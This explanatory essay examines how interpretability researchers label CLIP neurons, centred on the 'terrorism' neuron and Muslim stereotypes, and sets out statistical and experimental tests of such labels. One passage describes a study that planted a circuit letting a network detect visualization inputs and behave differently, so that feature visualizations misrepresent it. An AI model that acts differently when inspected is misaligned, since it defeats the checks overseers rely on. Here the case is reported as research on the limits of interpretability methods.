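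Cosine similarity cannot distinguish these claims, because the similarity of A to B is the same as the similarity of B to A. This limits the best evidence in the 2021 article. After Goh and colleagues subtracted the average response to 10,000 English words, the similarity between "Terrorist" and "Muslims" across the layer was 0.52. Only words containing "terror" scored higher. That is good evidence of an association, but it is equally consistent with the model having learned that news reports about terrorism tend to mention Muslims and with the model treating Muslims as likely terrorists.

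### Five explanations of the terrorism neuron

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from an experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and got apparently significant brain activity from a standard analysis. The paper argues that interpretability has a deeper problem than false positives of this kind, because several incompatible explanations often fit the same evidence equally well. It recommends testing findings against explicit alternatives. For the terrorism neuron there are at least five candidates, and each makes a different prediction:

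| Explanation | Prediction that sets it apart |
|---|---|
| A stereotype about people | The neuron fires for a Muslim family at a picnic more than for other families at similar picnics |
| A topic unit for news of conflict | It fires for soldiers and ruined buildings in Ukraine about as much as in Syria, and hardly at all for the picnic |
| Two unrelated concepts sharing a neuron | It fires for each concept separately, feature visualizations show two unrelated subjects, and other CLIP models do not repeat the pairing |
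| A response to printed words only | It stops firing when someone blurs the lettering, and photographs without text have no effect |
| A weak accidental response to part of a map | The response disappears on other maps, and names of countries and cities in the region have no effect |

The map explanation could account for the link with the Middle East, but not for "Islam", "Allah" and "Muslim" among the words that activate the neuron. Chance is also an unlikely explanation for those words, because the rest of the layer links "Terrorist" with "Muslims" too, and a chance pairing of unrelated concepts in one neuron should not show up across thousands of others.

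The printed-word explanation is harder to dismiss. The seven words and the similarity of 0.52 come from pictures of text, and the map response could also come from country names if the map had labels. Many neurons in this layer respond to photographs as well as words, so this one is less likely to respond only to text, but the article's text doesn't describe any photograph that activates it.

The two remaining explanations are the stereotype and the news topic, and the published evidence barely separates them. A news report about an attack by an Islamist group could easily contain all seven words. Goh and colleagues generally view these neurons as something like topics, which slightly favours the second explanation. That explanation would not make the neuron harmless, because if mosques or headscarves were among the signs of conflict it responds to, it would still activate more strongly for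 the family at the picnic. Both explanations could also be partly true, in which case the useful question is how much each kind of picture contributes.

There may even be no fact about which name is correct, because, as Harding points out, when two properties go together in the training data, it can be indeterminate which of them a model represents. If most of CLIP's training pictures of people from the region also showed soldiers or rubble, training may have done little to make the model distinguish the people from the war. A researcher can still show the model a picture of people from the region at a picnic and measure how it responds, and the result matters to those people whichever name is correct.

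### Conjoined neurons

The subjects that a polysemantic neuron responds to usually seem unrelated. Goh and colleagues found some exceptions in CLIP, which they call "conjoined" neurons. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and Philip, another to "Christmas" and "ass", and a third to actors and velociraptors. The subjects seem to overlap superficially, here in their spelling, and the neuron then generalises from each of them separately. A neuron that first responded to the letters "Phil" might therefore come to respond to both an American skyline and a Philippine flag.

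Goh and colleagues suggest several possible causes of the overlap. It may be left over from early in training, when the model could not yet tell the words apart. The model may still confuse them in some conditions, such as very large lettering. Sharing a neuron may also be an efficient way to fit many concepts into a limited number of neurons. They also allow that the pairings may be coincidences, since a few suspicious matches are likely with so many neurons and so many ways for two subjects to overlap.

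This makes it hard to establish that a neuron's two responses come from one meaningful connection. The angel neuron's link with Los Angeles, for example, is not evidence that the model considers Californians angelic. Similarly, "Islamist" and "Islamic State" both contain the name of the religion, so a model that learned to read those terms in pictures of terrorist attacks could carry part of the response over to the word "Islam" on a mosque's noticeboard.

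Spelling probably doesn't explain everything the terrorism neuron responds to, because "Allah" shares no obvious string of letters with "terrorism" or "attack". But one can't fully separate spelling from meaning, because people named the organisations after the religion, so the words share both. Better tests would use related content without the shared letters, such as the word "Ramadan" or a photograph of people praying with no visible text. If the neuron responds to those, it has generalised well beyond spelling, however the link began.

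### The objection that the model only mirrors its data

A defender of CLIP could accept that it associates the Middle East with terrorism and still deny that it is biased. They could argue that if the captions in its training data mention terrorism more often beside pictures from the region, the model accurately reflects those captions, and the people who wrote them are at fault.

This is partly right. In the statistical sense of "bias" (systematic error), a model that reproduces its data faithfully is not biased relative to that data. Some associations also reflect patterns outside the captions. For example, a large share of immigrants to the United States come from Latin America. Whether CLIP's associations match its captions is an empirical question, but let us assume for now that they do.

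Captions are still a poor record of the world. A bombing in Basra produces far more English captions than a quiet afternoon there. People also generalise readily from rare but frightening events. Leslie (2017), in *The original sin of cognition*, notes that people accept "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" although fewer than 1% of mosquitoes carry it. Leslie argues that people accept generalisations based on so few cases when the property is dangerous or appalling, and that this helps explain a class of prejudiced beliefs about social groups. If people who think this way wrote the captions, a model that copied them perfectly would also copy the exaggeration.

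Nor does CLIP's training reward it for copying frequencies. The wrong captions in a batch come from the whole collection, so a caption that is common everywhere gives little help in finding the right picture. For a sufficiently flexible model, the scores that minimise the training loss satisfy

$$\tau\,\mathrm{sim}(I,t)=\log\frac{p(t\mid I)}{p(t)}+\text{constant}$$

where $p(t\mid I)$ is how often caption $t$ goes with image $I$, and $p(t)$ is how often it occurs overall. The score therefore depends on how much more common the caption is with this picture than with pictures in general.

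In the invented collection above, captions about attacks accompany 2% of the region's pictures and 0.2% of all pictures, a ratio of 10. Suppose that captions about food accompany 10% of both, a ratio of 1, and treat each subject as a single caption. Given a street scene that reveals only the region, a zero-shot classifier choosing between the two would give "attack" a probability of 10/11, or 91%, even though food is five times as common as attacks in the region's captions. This would happen with a model that had learned its data perfectly, and the 91% would badly mislead anyone who took it as the chance that the picture shows an attack.

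Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016), in *Stereotypes*, describe human stereotypes in similar terms. In their economic model, people judging a group give too much weight to types that are more common in it than in a comparison group. The resulting beliefs contain a "kernel of truth", because the difference between the groups is real, but they can be badly wrong about what most members are like. Bordalo and colleagues link inaccurate stereotypes to neglect of base rates, meaning how common something is in the first place. The resemblance to CLIP is only partial, since a real model approximates the ideal scores and a picture usually gives it much more information than the region. But the resemblance does mean that a model can be trained faithfully on captions and still produce stereotyped output.

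Even a correct frequency for a group would not justify a judgement about one of its members. Suppose one in 50,000 members of a group commits a certain crime, compared with one in 500,000 other people. Members are ten times as likely to commit the crime, but 49,999 in every 50,000 do not. An archive search can reasonably use this ratio to decide which news photographs to show first, but a border system that flagged travellers because they looked like members of the group would be wrong about almost everyone it flagged.

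## How the interpreter can supply the meaning

The "terrorism" neuron in CLIP's image encoder is a channel whose activation is high for some pictures and low for others. Goh and colleagues named it by hand after looking at inputs that raise its activation. Somebody had to choose the pictures, decide how many of the strongest responses to look at, name what they had in common, and pick a few neurons out of thousands to write about. Each step can add meaning that is not in the network. Any one of them can make the difference between describing a neuron as responding to news about conflict and describing it as linking Muslims with violence.

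### From activations to a name

Researchers can only observe how a unit responds to the images they show it. Goh and colleagues searched only English words for the ones that most strongly activate each neuron, so the immigration neuron's list could not include Spanish words. CLIP does read some Spanish, as another neuron responds to "Gracias" and "Felicidades". If the immigration neuron responds even more strongly to ordinary Spanish words, "immigration" is the wrong name for it, but an English-only search could not detect this.

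A reader's interpretation also depends on how much of the ranking they see. The article lists seven words that activate the terrorism neuron, without their activations or ranks. "Islam" might be the sixth strongest word, which would put the religion close to the neuron's main subject, or the six-hundredth, which would make it a weak secondary response of the kind that most neurons in this layer have. Even a complete list of the strongest responses can mislead, because weaker activations are far more common. The East Africa neuron, for example, fires most strongly for flags and country names, but its medium activations seem to be mostly about ethnicity.

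Labelling programs choose from a list that a person supplied, such as the captions that Gandelsman and colleagues matched to attention heads. If the list contains "terrorism" but not "air raid" or "checkpoint", the program will label a neuron that responds to air raids or checkpoints as "terrorism".

A unit's name can also leave unclear what activates it. In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) point out that a sparse-autoencoder feature labelled "dog" may respond to the whole animal or mainly to a local texture such as fur. To distinguish the two, they crop a picture twice, shifting the second crop by one patch, and measure how far the feature's activation moves within the area both crops share. The activation stays in place if the feature is tied to local content, and tends to move if it depends on the wider scene. Similarly, the description of neuron 1257, "dark-skinned people and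 gorillas", lists what is in the pictures but not which part of them activates the neuron.

People can also only name what they recognise. Goh and colleagues could not say how the Africa neurons differed, so the gap in their knowledge was obvious. Such a gap is harder to notice when a familiar stereotype brings a label to mind at once. For instance, the flags of Saudi Arabia and Islamic State both carry the Muslim declaration of faith in Arabic, which also appears on mosques and in family homes. Someone who cannot read it could easily mistake a neuron that responds to that sentence for a neuron about extremism.

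### One neuron, three subjects

The best demonstration that the choice of dataset can determine a neuron's label comes from BERT, a language model. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran about 625,000 sentences from four collections through the model and looked at those that most activated neurons in its final layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a set of Quora questions asked what various songs mean. The top sentences from a set of Wikipedia passages began with a date and reported an event, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. Those from a collection of novels described people pulling documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of briefcases and pockets. Anyone using only one of these collections would have given the neuron a clear and confident label.

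To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues showed annotators ten sentences at a time and asked whether they shared a pattern. Some sets were the top sentences for a neuron, some were the top sentences for a random direction (an arbitrary combination of neurons), and some were ten sentences drawn at random. Two annotators judged each set, without knowing whether it was a random draw:

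| Source of the ten sentences | Number examined | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Random directions | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random draws | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The low figure for random draws means that annotators were not simply inventing patterns in the top sentences. But random directions yielded patterns as often as neurons did, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. The paper attributes these results to the way BERT places similar sentences close together and each collection in its own region. The sentences furthest out in any direction are therefore likely to be close to each other, and so to share a topic, whatever the direction represents.

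Annotators also differed a great deal. One found 40 patterns in 25 sets of sentences, while another found 23 in 40.

Some of BERT's directions kept their meaning across all four collections. The team checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. This held for 23% to 30% of the combinations of neuron and word within a single collection, but for only 1.9% in all four. A researcher who uses one collection will therefore find many more meanings that don't hold across all four than meanings that do.

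CLIP is a different model, so the result may not fully carry over. Goh and colleagues say that, in their experience, individual CLIP neurons are more interpretable than random directions, a difference that did not appear in BERT. They also combined evidence from photographs, printed words and feature visualizations, which is a partial safeguard. Still, the terrorism neuron might, like neuron 221, seem to mean different things in different datasets. Its top pictures might be bombings in a news archive, minarets in a collection of holiday photographs, and men in balaclavas in a film database.

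### Pictures that a computer makes to order

Feature visualization seems to avoid the problem because it needs no collection of photographs. The picture comes from the network, and a person only has to recognise what is in it.

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) tried to make feature visualizations misleading. They added a small circuit of units to Inception-V1, an older image classifier. One unit detects, with more than 99% accuracy, whether the input is a natural photograph or an image being generated for a visualization, and the circuit then behaves differently in the two cases. A unit that responds to feathers in photographs could now produce a visualization of a doughnut or the Mona Lisa. Doing this to every unit in the last layer lowered the network's accuracy on ImageNet only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a second technique, they gave all 512 units in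 one layer of another network nearly identical visualizations without changing its accuracy.

Nobody suspects OpenAI of tampering with CLIP, so the team's test of an unmodified network matters more here. They took visualizations for the final units of Inception-V1, whose correct labels are known, and fed them back into the network. If a visualization of "cat" captures how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units in the earlier layers as photographs of cats do. But in the first two thirds of the layers, its activations resembled those for cat photographs only about as much as activations for photographs of unrelated things do. The similarity rose only in the last third.

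Geirhos and colleagues also proved that, however good the technique, nobody can tell from a unit's feature visualization whether an ordinary photograph will activate it strongly or weakly without making strong assumptions about the unit. Feature visualization searches for the input that activates a unit most, and a function's maximum puts almost no limit on its values elsewhere. They recommend using the method to form hypotheses but not to confirm them.

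This weakens one piece of reasoning in the 2021 article. Goh and colleagues used feature visualization to decide that a neuron in the same Inception network responds separately to cars and to cats' heads. The picture is a good reason to suspect that, but the decisive evidence would be how the neuron responds to photographs of each, and the same is true of neuron 1257.

Researchers can also choose a theme for a visualization of a CLIP neuron. A small classifier learns to distinguish pictures on that theme from other pictures, using activations in CLIP's lower layers, and the optimization then favours whatever the classifier associates with the theme. A researcher who asks for a face can get one even if faces contribute little to the neuron's activation on ordinary photographs. For the article's overview of neuron families, the team picked whichever visualization best illustrated each neuron.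 That is reasonable for an illustration, but the pictures are then not independent support for the neurons' labels.

### How well people predict a neuron

One can test whether an interpreter understands a unit, without having to agree on a name for it, by asking which of two new images will activate it more. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, did this for 767 units in nine vision models, two of them CLIP models, and collected more than 130,000 answers from over 1,900 people. Participants saw nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine at the opposite extreme, then chose between two new images, where guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

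People were right about 80% of the time for every model when the examples were photographs. Someone who knew 60% of the answers and guessed the rest would get the same score. People did worse with feature visualizations for every model where the team tried them.

Those questions were the easiest possible, because the new images also came from the extremes. For an ordinary ResNet-50 and its CLIP counterpart, the researchers then took the new images from the 99th and 1st percentiles of the unit's activations. An image at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more strongly than 99% of ImageNet images do, but accuracy dropped sharply, and with feature visualizations it fell close to chance. People who study a unit's top images evidently learn what those images look like, but much less about how the unit responds to other images.

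Some of these results favor the 2021 labels. Zimmermann and colleagues chose units at random from many layers, and in both CLIP models the later layers were clearly easier to predict. Goh and colleagues worked on the last convolutional layer and looked at hundreds of images per neuron, so they probably understood their neurons better than these participants did. But a secondary response is by definition weaker than the main one. If the terrorism neuron responds to photographs of mosques, those photographs are probably not among its very top images, and people predicted badly for images below the very top.

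The participants all lived in the United States, Canada, Britain, Ireland, Australia or New Zealand. That hardly matters for a neuron that detects wheels, but for one that detects Yemen, people from the region might well do better.

### Scoring a label

A common way to check a label is to show people the images that activate a neuron most and ask whether the label fits them. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, found that this check cannot detect a label that is too general. Their example is a neuron that fires for dogs and cats. The label "animal" fits every image that activates it, so "animal" gets the same perfect score as "pet".

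One study tested 18 methods for scoring how well a label fits a neuron, using two sanity checks. One check doubled the set of images that count as matching the label by adding random ones, and the other removed half of the matching images at random. Both changes make a good label worse, so a sound method should lower its score. Methods that used only the images that activate the neuron most detected the removals almost every time but never detected the additions. Only five methods passed both checks, including intersection over union (IoU), which divides the number of images that both match the label and activate the neuron by the number that do either.

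Another of the five, the correlation between label and activation, did best in a further experiment on neurons whose function the researchers already knew. It scored 0.88 out of 1 for ranking correct labels above incorrect ones, compared with 0.67 for judging the top images.

Suppose that 40 pictures in an invented collection of 1,000 strongly activate the terrorism neuron. Of these, 28 show attacks in the Middle East, 8 show peaceful scenes there, 2 show attacks elsewhere and 2 show neither an attack nor the region. The collection contains 200 pictures from the Middle East and 50 pictures of attacks, and 30 pictures belong to both groups.

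| Label | Activating pictures that fit the label | Fitting pictures that activate the neuron | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle East | 36 of 40 (90%) | 36 of 200 (18%) | 18% |
| Attacks | 30 of 40 (75%) | 30 of 50 (60%) | 50% |
| Attacks in the Middle East | 28 of 40 (70%) | 28 of 30 (93%) | 67% |

Someone who looked only at the 40 top pictures would name the neuron "Middle East", although 164 of the 200 pictures from the region do not activate it. OpenAI's blog post and the *Distill* article differ on the name, with one describing a "Middle East" neuron and the other a "terrorism" neuron. The top images alone are not enough to determine which name is better.

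The best label in the table does not capture a regional difference in the neuron's responses. Peaceful scenes from the Middle East activate it 8 times in 170, and peaceful scenes from everywhere else 2 times in 780, so the Middle Eastern scenes activate it about 18 times as often. A label can be accurate, fairly neutral and high-scoring even when the neuron responds differently to ordinary pictures of a region, so auditors who care about stereotypes need to measure that difference directly.

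Oikarinen and colleagues also advise scoring a label on different images from the ones used to propose it. Otherwise the label scores higher for describing chance features of one sample.

### Random networks as a control

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sorts the ways in which an interpretation can fail into four kinds. Applied to the terrorism neuron, they look like this:

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
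|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on the sample, or on how many comparisons the researcher made | A second set of photographs suggests another label |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly | No short phrase covers everything the neuron responds to |
| Non-identifiability | Incompatible explanations fit equally well | The evidence fits both a stereotype and a news topic |
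| Mismatch with the claim | The researcher measures one thing and makes a claim about another | Responses to printed words become a claim about how CLIP treats people |

Ordinary statistics can deal with the first kind. For much of the fourth, the paper proposes a control: run the same analysis on a network of the same design with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, so an analysis that finds a meaning in it is finding something that training did not put there. Let $T$ be the score of the interpretation in the trained network and $T_1,\dots,T_B$ the scores that the same method achieves in $B$ randomized ones. The p-value is

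$$\hat p=\frac{1+\text{number of } T_b \text{ that are at least } T}{B+1}$$

If none of 20 random networks matches the trained one, this gives 1/21, or just under 0.05.

In one of the paper's experiments, simple classifiers read the sentiment of film reviews from BERT's activations. At every layer they did far better than guessing, but not significantly better than control classifiers trained on 100 random versions of BERT. A random network scrambles its input without destroying it, so a classifier can still use the words of a review, which reveal a lot about its sentiment.

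In another experiment, a classifier estimated the latitude and longitude of places from the language model Pythia's representations of their names. The word vectors that enter the network already predicted about 45% of the variation in location, and 38% was still predictable after random layers had processed them. The trained network's final layers did clearly better than the random ones, so Pythia had learned some geography in those layers, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

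In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of ordinary and randomized Pythia models of many sizes. An automatic pipeline then labeled the features and scored the labels. In many settings the scores were similar for both kinds of model, so a high average score does not establish that the model learned the features.

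A control for CLIP's region neurons could start from a count by Goh and colleagues, who found 64 neurons in RN50x4 whose five top-ranked words are all geographic. One would randomize the image encoder's weights, show it pictures of the same words, count such neurons again, and repeat this for 20 or more sets of weights. The trained network would almost certainly have more of them, because a random network cannot read and would probably group words by length and shape. That would confirm that training produced the region neurons, which few people doubt, but it would not help decide whether "terrorism" is the right name for one of them.

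A harder test would keep the trained network and compare its neurons with random directions in the same layer, which draw on the same information but don't divide it into the original units. Labellers would examine neurons and random directions in a mixed order, without knowing which was which. If they reported combinations of terrorism and Islam just as often for the random directions, the association would belong to the layer as a whole, and there would be no reason to single out neuron 1895. If they found the combination mainly in one neuron, the evidence linking that neuron to the association would be much stronger.

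Goh and colleagues report neither control. The closest they come is a remark, without figures, that neurons seem more interpretable than random directions. The experiments in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* and those by Heap and colleagues used language models.

Holding the whole 2021 article to this standard would be unfair. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses, and a first survey of thousands of neurons is exploratory almost by definition. But the standard does apply when someone cites the result as evidence that a model is biased.

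### Finding coincidences among thousands of neurons

Large searches produce coincidences. Suppose (the figure is invented) that each neuron has a 1 in 500 chance of responding to two things that would strike a reader as an offensive pairing, for reasons unconnected with any stereotype. RN50x4 has 2,560 neurons in the layer that Goh and colleagues studied, so the expected number of such pairings is

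$$2560\times\frac{1}{500}\approx 5$$

If the neurons are independent, the chance of finding at least one accidental pairing is over 99%, and the chance of finding three or more is about 88%. A blog post that described three of them would be accurate about each neuron but still give readers a false impression of the model. To keep the chance of any accidental pairing below 5%, the researchers would need a criterion that a neuron would meet by accident only about once in 51,000 times.

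Nobody knows the true rate, and it depends on what counts as striking. The more groups and unpleasant subjects a reader has in mind, the more pairings qualify, and people usually decide what qualifies after seeing the neuron. Goh and colleagues disclose some of their selection, noting, for instance, that they cherry-picked the texts that illustrate their emotion neurons from a set of 28. Journalists then select again, and they are unlikely to report unsurprising neurons, such as the one that links cold with the Arctic.

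The calculation is much less damaging to a pairing that someone specified in advance. Suppose a researcher writes down "terrorism and Islam" before opening the catalogue, and the chance of that pairing arising by accident is 1 in 100,000 per neuron. The expected number of accidental matches in the layer is then about 0.03, so finding one would be good evidence of a real connection. The terrorism neuron falls between a pairing named in advance and one noticed afterwards. There is no sign that the team named it beforehand, but it matches one of the best-known stereotypes in the English-speaking world, which almost anyone would have listed. The similarity between "Terrorist" and "Muslims" across the whole layer also does not depend on having picked one neuron out of thousands. Neuron 1257 has no published support of that kind, so coincidence is a more serious possibility for it.

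### When a hand-made label is right

The 2021 labels may still be right. People who have looked at hundreds of images may well have noticed something real. In the experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues, crowd workers with 18 examples and no training in machine learning did far better than chance on the easy questions. But each label is a hypothesis, and testing it requires predicting how the unit will respond to images that weren't used to choose the label.

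Goh and colleagues did this once, on a small scale. While sorting pictures for the Trump neuron, they noticed that images about Black and gay rights lowered its activation, but they had only four such images. So they searched Google Images for "black rights" and "gay rights" and took ten top results for each without checking the activations first. The new pictures also lowered the activation, mostly by three to six standard deviations. Photographs of Martin Luther King Jr. and rainbow flags had a stronger effect than more general symbols, such as teenagers with raised fists. Twenty pictures is a small sample, and the team chose the search terms, but the idea would have failed if the new pictures had had no effect.

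No one has run a comparable test of the terrorism neuron's published label on photographs. Such a test could also show that the label is too mild. Interpreters miss meanings as well as add them. For example, a viewer who had never heard of Pepe the Frog would have recorded only that CLIP's Russia neurons respond to a cartoon frog.

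## Measuring what a unit responds to

The argument from unit to bias begins with two premises about activations. The first is that the unit responds to both a group and a concept, and the second is that one learned connection produces both responses. Researchers can test these premises without agreeing on a name for the unit, as long as they look at more than the pictures that activate it most.

### Conditional-probability plots

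The most thorough measurements in the 2021 article are conditional-probability plots, which show what share of the pictures at each level of activation belongs to each of several categories. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, had used the method on a neuron that detects curved lines in InceptionV1. It has five steps:

1. Run a large collection of pictures through the encoder and record the neuron's activation for each.
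2. Divide the range between the lowest and the highest activation into bands of equal width.
3. Draw the same number of pictures from each band.
4. Have a person sort the pictures into categories without seeing the activations.
5. Plot the share of each category in each band.

Sampling by band matters because a random sample of a few hundred pictures would contain almost no strong activations. The number of pictures falls roughly exponentially as activation rises, and Goh and colleagues had to check millions to fill the outermost bands. The plots use the neuron's value before the network replaces negative numbers with zero, so they also show which pictures push the neuron down.

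The team labelled about 650 pictures for the Trump neuron. More than 90% of the pictures with activations over 30 standard deviations above zero were related to Donald Trump.

Hiding the activations stops the labeller from adjusting a label to fit the neuron, but the labeller can still overlook a category. Cammarata, who did the labelling, chose categories with a hypothesis about each neuron in mind. A label also describes the whole picture, although the neuron may respond to only part of it. For example, many of the pictures that most strongly activated the curve neuron showed clocks, so a labeller who had thought of clocks but not of curves could have produced a clear but misleading plot.

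### The East Africa neuron

The plot most relevant to stereotypes is for the "East Africa" neuron, based on more than 400 pictures. At strong activations, Goh and colleagues found flags, country names, maps, web domains, television networks and mobile phone companies. Medium activations were much more common and mostly related to ethnicity. This was the first neuron they had studied closely in which the subject changed so distinctly between activation levels.

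Someone who saw only the top examples would probably have described this as a neuron for African countries and their symbols, and would have missed its weaker response to the way people look. Because of that response, it may respond to a Black family in Chicago as well as one in Nairobi. People of African descent may only be more common among the weaker responses, because the plot's caption also mentions them among the strongest.

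The team's tentative explanation is that every picture of a person gives weak evidence about region, whereas a flag gives strong evidence but rarely appears. If so, other region neurons may well show the same pattern.

The plot also showed that many of the neuron's strongest negative activations were for weapons, such as handguns and military vehicles. A stereotypical association between Africa and war would have produced the opposite result. Goh and colleagues speculate that this may be because Ghana, the country name that activates the neuron most, ranks as more peaceful than most African countries.

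Some neurons in other vision models also respond to different subjects at different activation levels. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) describes one in an ImageNet classifier that activates strongly for snow and skiing and more weakly for dog-like animals. Oikarinen and Weng also switched off each neuron in turn and measured how the classifier's predictions changed. On average, the 0.2% of pictures that activated a neuron most accounted for only 1.5% of its total effect, and the top 10% accounted for 31%. CLIP's figures may differ, but a weak response to many ordinary pictures could matter more than a strong response to a few.

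The article has no such plot for the terrorism or immigration neuron. If the terrorism neuron resembles the East Africa one, the pictures that activate it most strongly could show bombings, while those that activate it moderately could show soldiers, mosques or just men with beards. Soldiers would support the view that the neuron tracks news about conflict. Men with beards would be much more worrying, because they would suggest that it links terrorism to how people look. Labelling another 400 pictures would probably show which it responds to.

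### Precision and recall

Even a good plot leaves out half of what an auditor needs. Precision is the share of a unit's strong activations that belong to a category. Recall is the share of the category that activates the unit strongly. Here is an invented example with a million pictures:

| | Shows the region | Does not show it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit fires strongly | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Unit does not fire strongly | 1,920 | 997,980 | 999,900 |
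| Total | 2,000 | 998,000 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is 80 out of 100, or 80%, and recall is 80 out of 2,000, or 4%. The unit looks like a fairly reliable detector of the region, but it misses 96% of the region's pictures.

A conditional-probability plot shows precision because it describes what the pictures at a given activation level contain. The 1,920 missed pictures would hardly appear in it. If the labeller drew 50 pictures from the 999,900 without a strong activation, there would be about a 9% chance that at least one showed the region. Goh and colleagues point out this limitation.

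One could in principle estimate recall by weighting each band by how common it is, but small labelling errors would ruin the estimate. If the labeller marked one in 500 of the irrelevant pictures in the bottom row as showing the region, that would wrongly add about 2,000 pictures to the category and cut the estimated recall from 4% to 2%. Partly for this reason, Cammarata and colleagues chose not to publish a precision–recall curve for their curve neuron. They instead weighted each band by its contribution to the neuron's average activation, and by that measure curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55%.

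(Readers who consult Oikarinen and colleagues should know that they use the two terms the other way round, because they treat the label as a prediction of the neuron's activity.)

A unit with a sensible-looking label can still have low recall. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new texts resembling those that activated a feature, then checked whether the feature fired on them. Of 1,347 features with very high interpretability scores, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Most features did well, and the features came from a language model rather than CLIP, but reading only the top examples would not have revealed the failures.

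The useful measurement for studying stereotypes compares a unit's responses to peaceful scenes from the Middle East with its responses to peaceful scenes from elsewhere. A plot of precision cannot replace this comparison, because it starts from images grouped by how strongly they activate the unit, while the comparison starts from images chosen by category.

Goh and colleagues measured how strongly the Trump neuron responds to pictures of different people. They searched Google Images for eleven public figures "giving a speech at a microphone", removed pictures without a clear view of the face, and compared the neuron's typical activation for each person. Keeping the scene roughly constant makes it easier to attribute differences in activation to the person shown. Goh and colleagues caution that an image search may not return a representative sample.

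### What similarities between printed words show

The best published evidence for a link in CLIP between terrorism and Muslims is a similarity of 0.52 between pictures of the words "Terrorist" and "Muslims", which Goh and colleagues obtained after a correction. Without the correction, "Terrorism" and "Muslim" had a similarity of about 0.98, but this higher figure is much weaker evidence.

All these pictures show black letters on a white background, and much of the layer's response is to that. If $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the activation vectors for two words and $m$ is the average over 10,000 English words, the corrected similarity is

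$$\frac{(w_1-m)\cdot(w_2-m)}{\|w_1-m\|\,\|w_2-m\|}$$

Subtracting $m$ removes what the word pictures have in common. To see how much this matters, suppose that each vector consists of a shared part and a part specific to the word, at right angles to each other, and that the shared part is 4.8 times as long. If the specific parts have similarity $s$, the uncorrected similarity is

$$\frac{4.8^2+s}{4.8^2+1}$$

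With $s=0.52$ this gives 0.98. With $s=0$, for two unrelated words, it still gives 0.96. The length of 4.8 is an assumption, chosen to fit the two published figures, which are for slightly different pairs of words. Even so, the calculation shows why an uncorrected 0.98 need not be remarkable.

The same problem affects CLIP's output vectors. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) reports that the average similarity between images from a standard collection was around 0.3 and fell to zero after the same kind of correction. Later work still uses this correction, including *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026).

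The 0.52 score for "Muslims" is hard to interpret without the scores for comparable words. Only words containing "terror" scored higher, so words such as "Christians" must have scored lower if they were on the list, but the article does not report how much lower. If "Christians" scored 0.50, the layer would mostly be linking terrorism with religious groups in general, and if it scored 0.10, the link would be specific to Muslims. A list of the words closest to "Muslims" would also help, because "Muslims" can be near the top of the list for "Terrorist" while "Terrorist" is far down the list for "Muslims", behind "Mosque", "Ramadan" and hundreds of others.

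Spelling affects these similarities too. In the article's lists of nearest words, "Francis" is close to "France" and "Lightbox" is close to "xbox". "Terrorist" and "Muslims" are spelled so differently that spelling probably explains little of their score.

The larger difficulty is that these pictures contain only text and show no Muslims. CLIP's responses to a word and to the thing it names are related, but not closely enough to use one as a measure of the other. *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP* (Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau, 2022) tested whether a CLIP vision transformer could match photographs with pictures of printed category names. It was right for 15.6% of photographs of places and 10.6% of ImageNet photographs. This was far better than chance, but the same model scored 37% and 57%, respectively, when the names were supplied as text captions. It could also match pictures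 of nonsense strings with their typed versions, which suggests that it recognizes letters partly without relying on meaning.

Later work traced some of CLIP's reading of printed text to specific attention heads. *Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) found that a small set of heads, at most about 10% of the total, carries much of the information from printed text to the output. Switching them off made several CLIP models much harder to fool with misleading words and barely changed their accuracy on ordinary pictures. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar division in five CLIP models, with some heads mainly handling text and others mainly handling objects. All of these models are vision transformers. RN50x4 has no attention heads before the layer that Goh and colleagues studied, so these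 results do not show how its neurons divide the processing of text and objects.

The word similarities also call for caution because the printed word "Muslims" tends to appear in headlines, on placards and on book covers, where terrorism is a much more likely subject than in everyday photographs. CLIP could have learned a strong link between the words "Muslims" and "terrorism" from screenshots of news sites and have no comparable response to photographs of Muslims, or it could have both. The similarities are a good reason to test photographs, but they cannot replace that test.

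### Maps and place names

Goh and colleagues recommend checking a neuron's link with a region on several maps and with place names. The map check is easy to run because a convolutional neuron has a separate activation for each location in the picture, so a researcher can see which part of the map it responds to. The maps should differ in colour, projection and cropping, and at least some should have no labels, because the neuron might otherwise be responding to a patch of yellow or to the word "Iraq". A failed check is weaker evidence against a link with a small place, since neurons for New York or for Israel and Palestine may not fire on a world map at all, according to the article.

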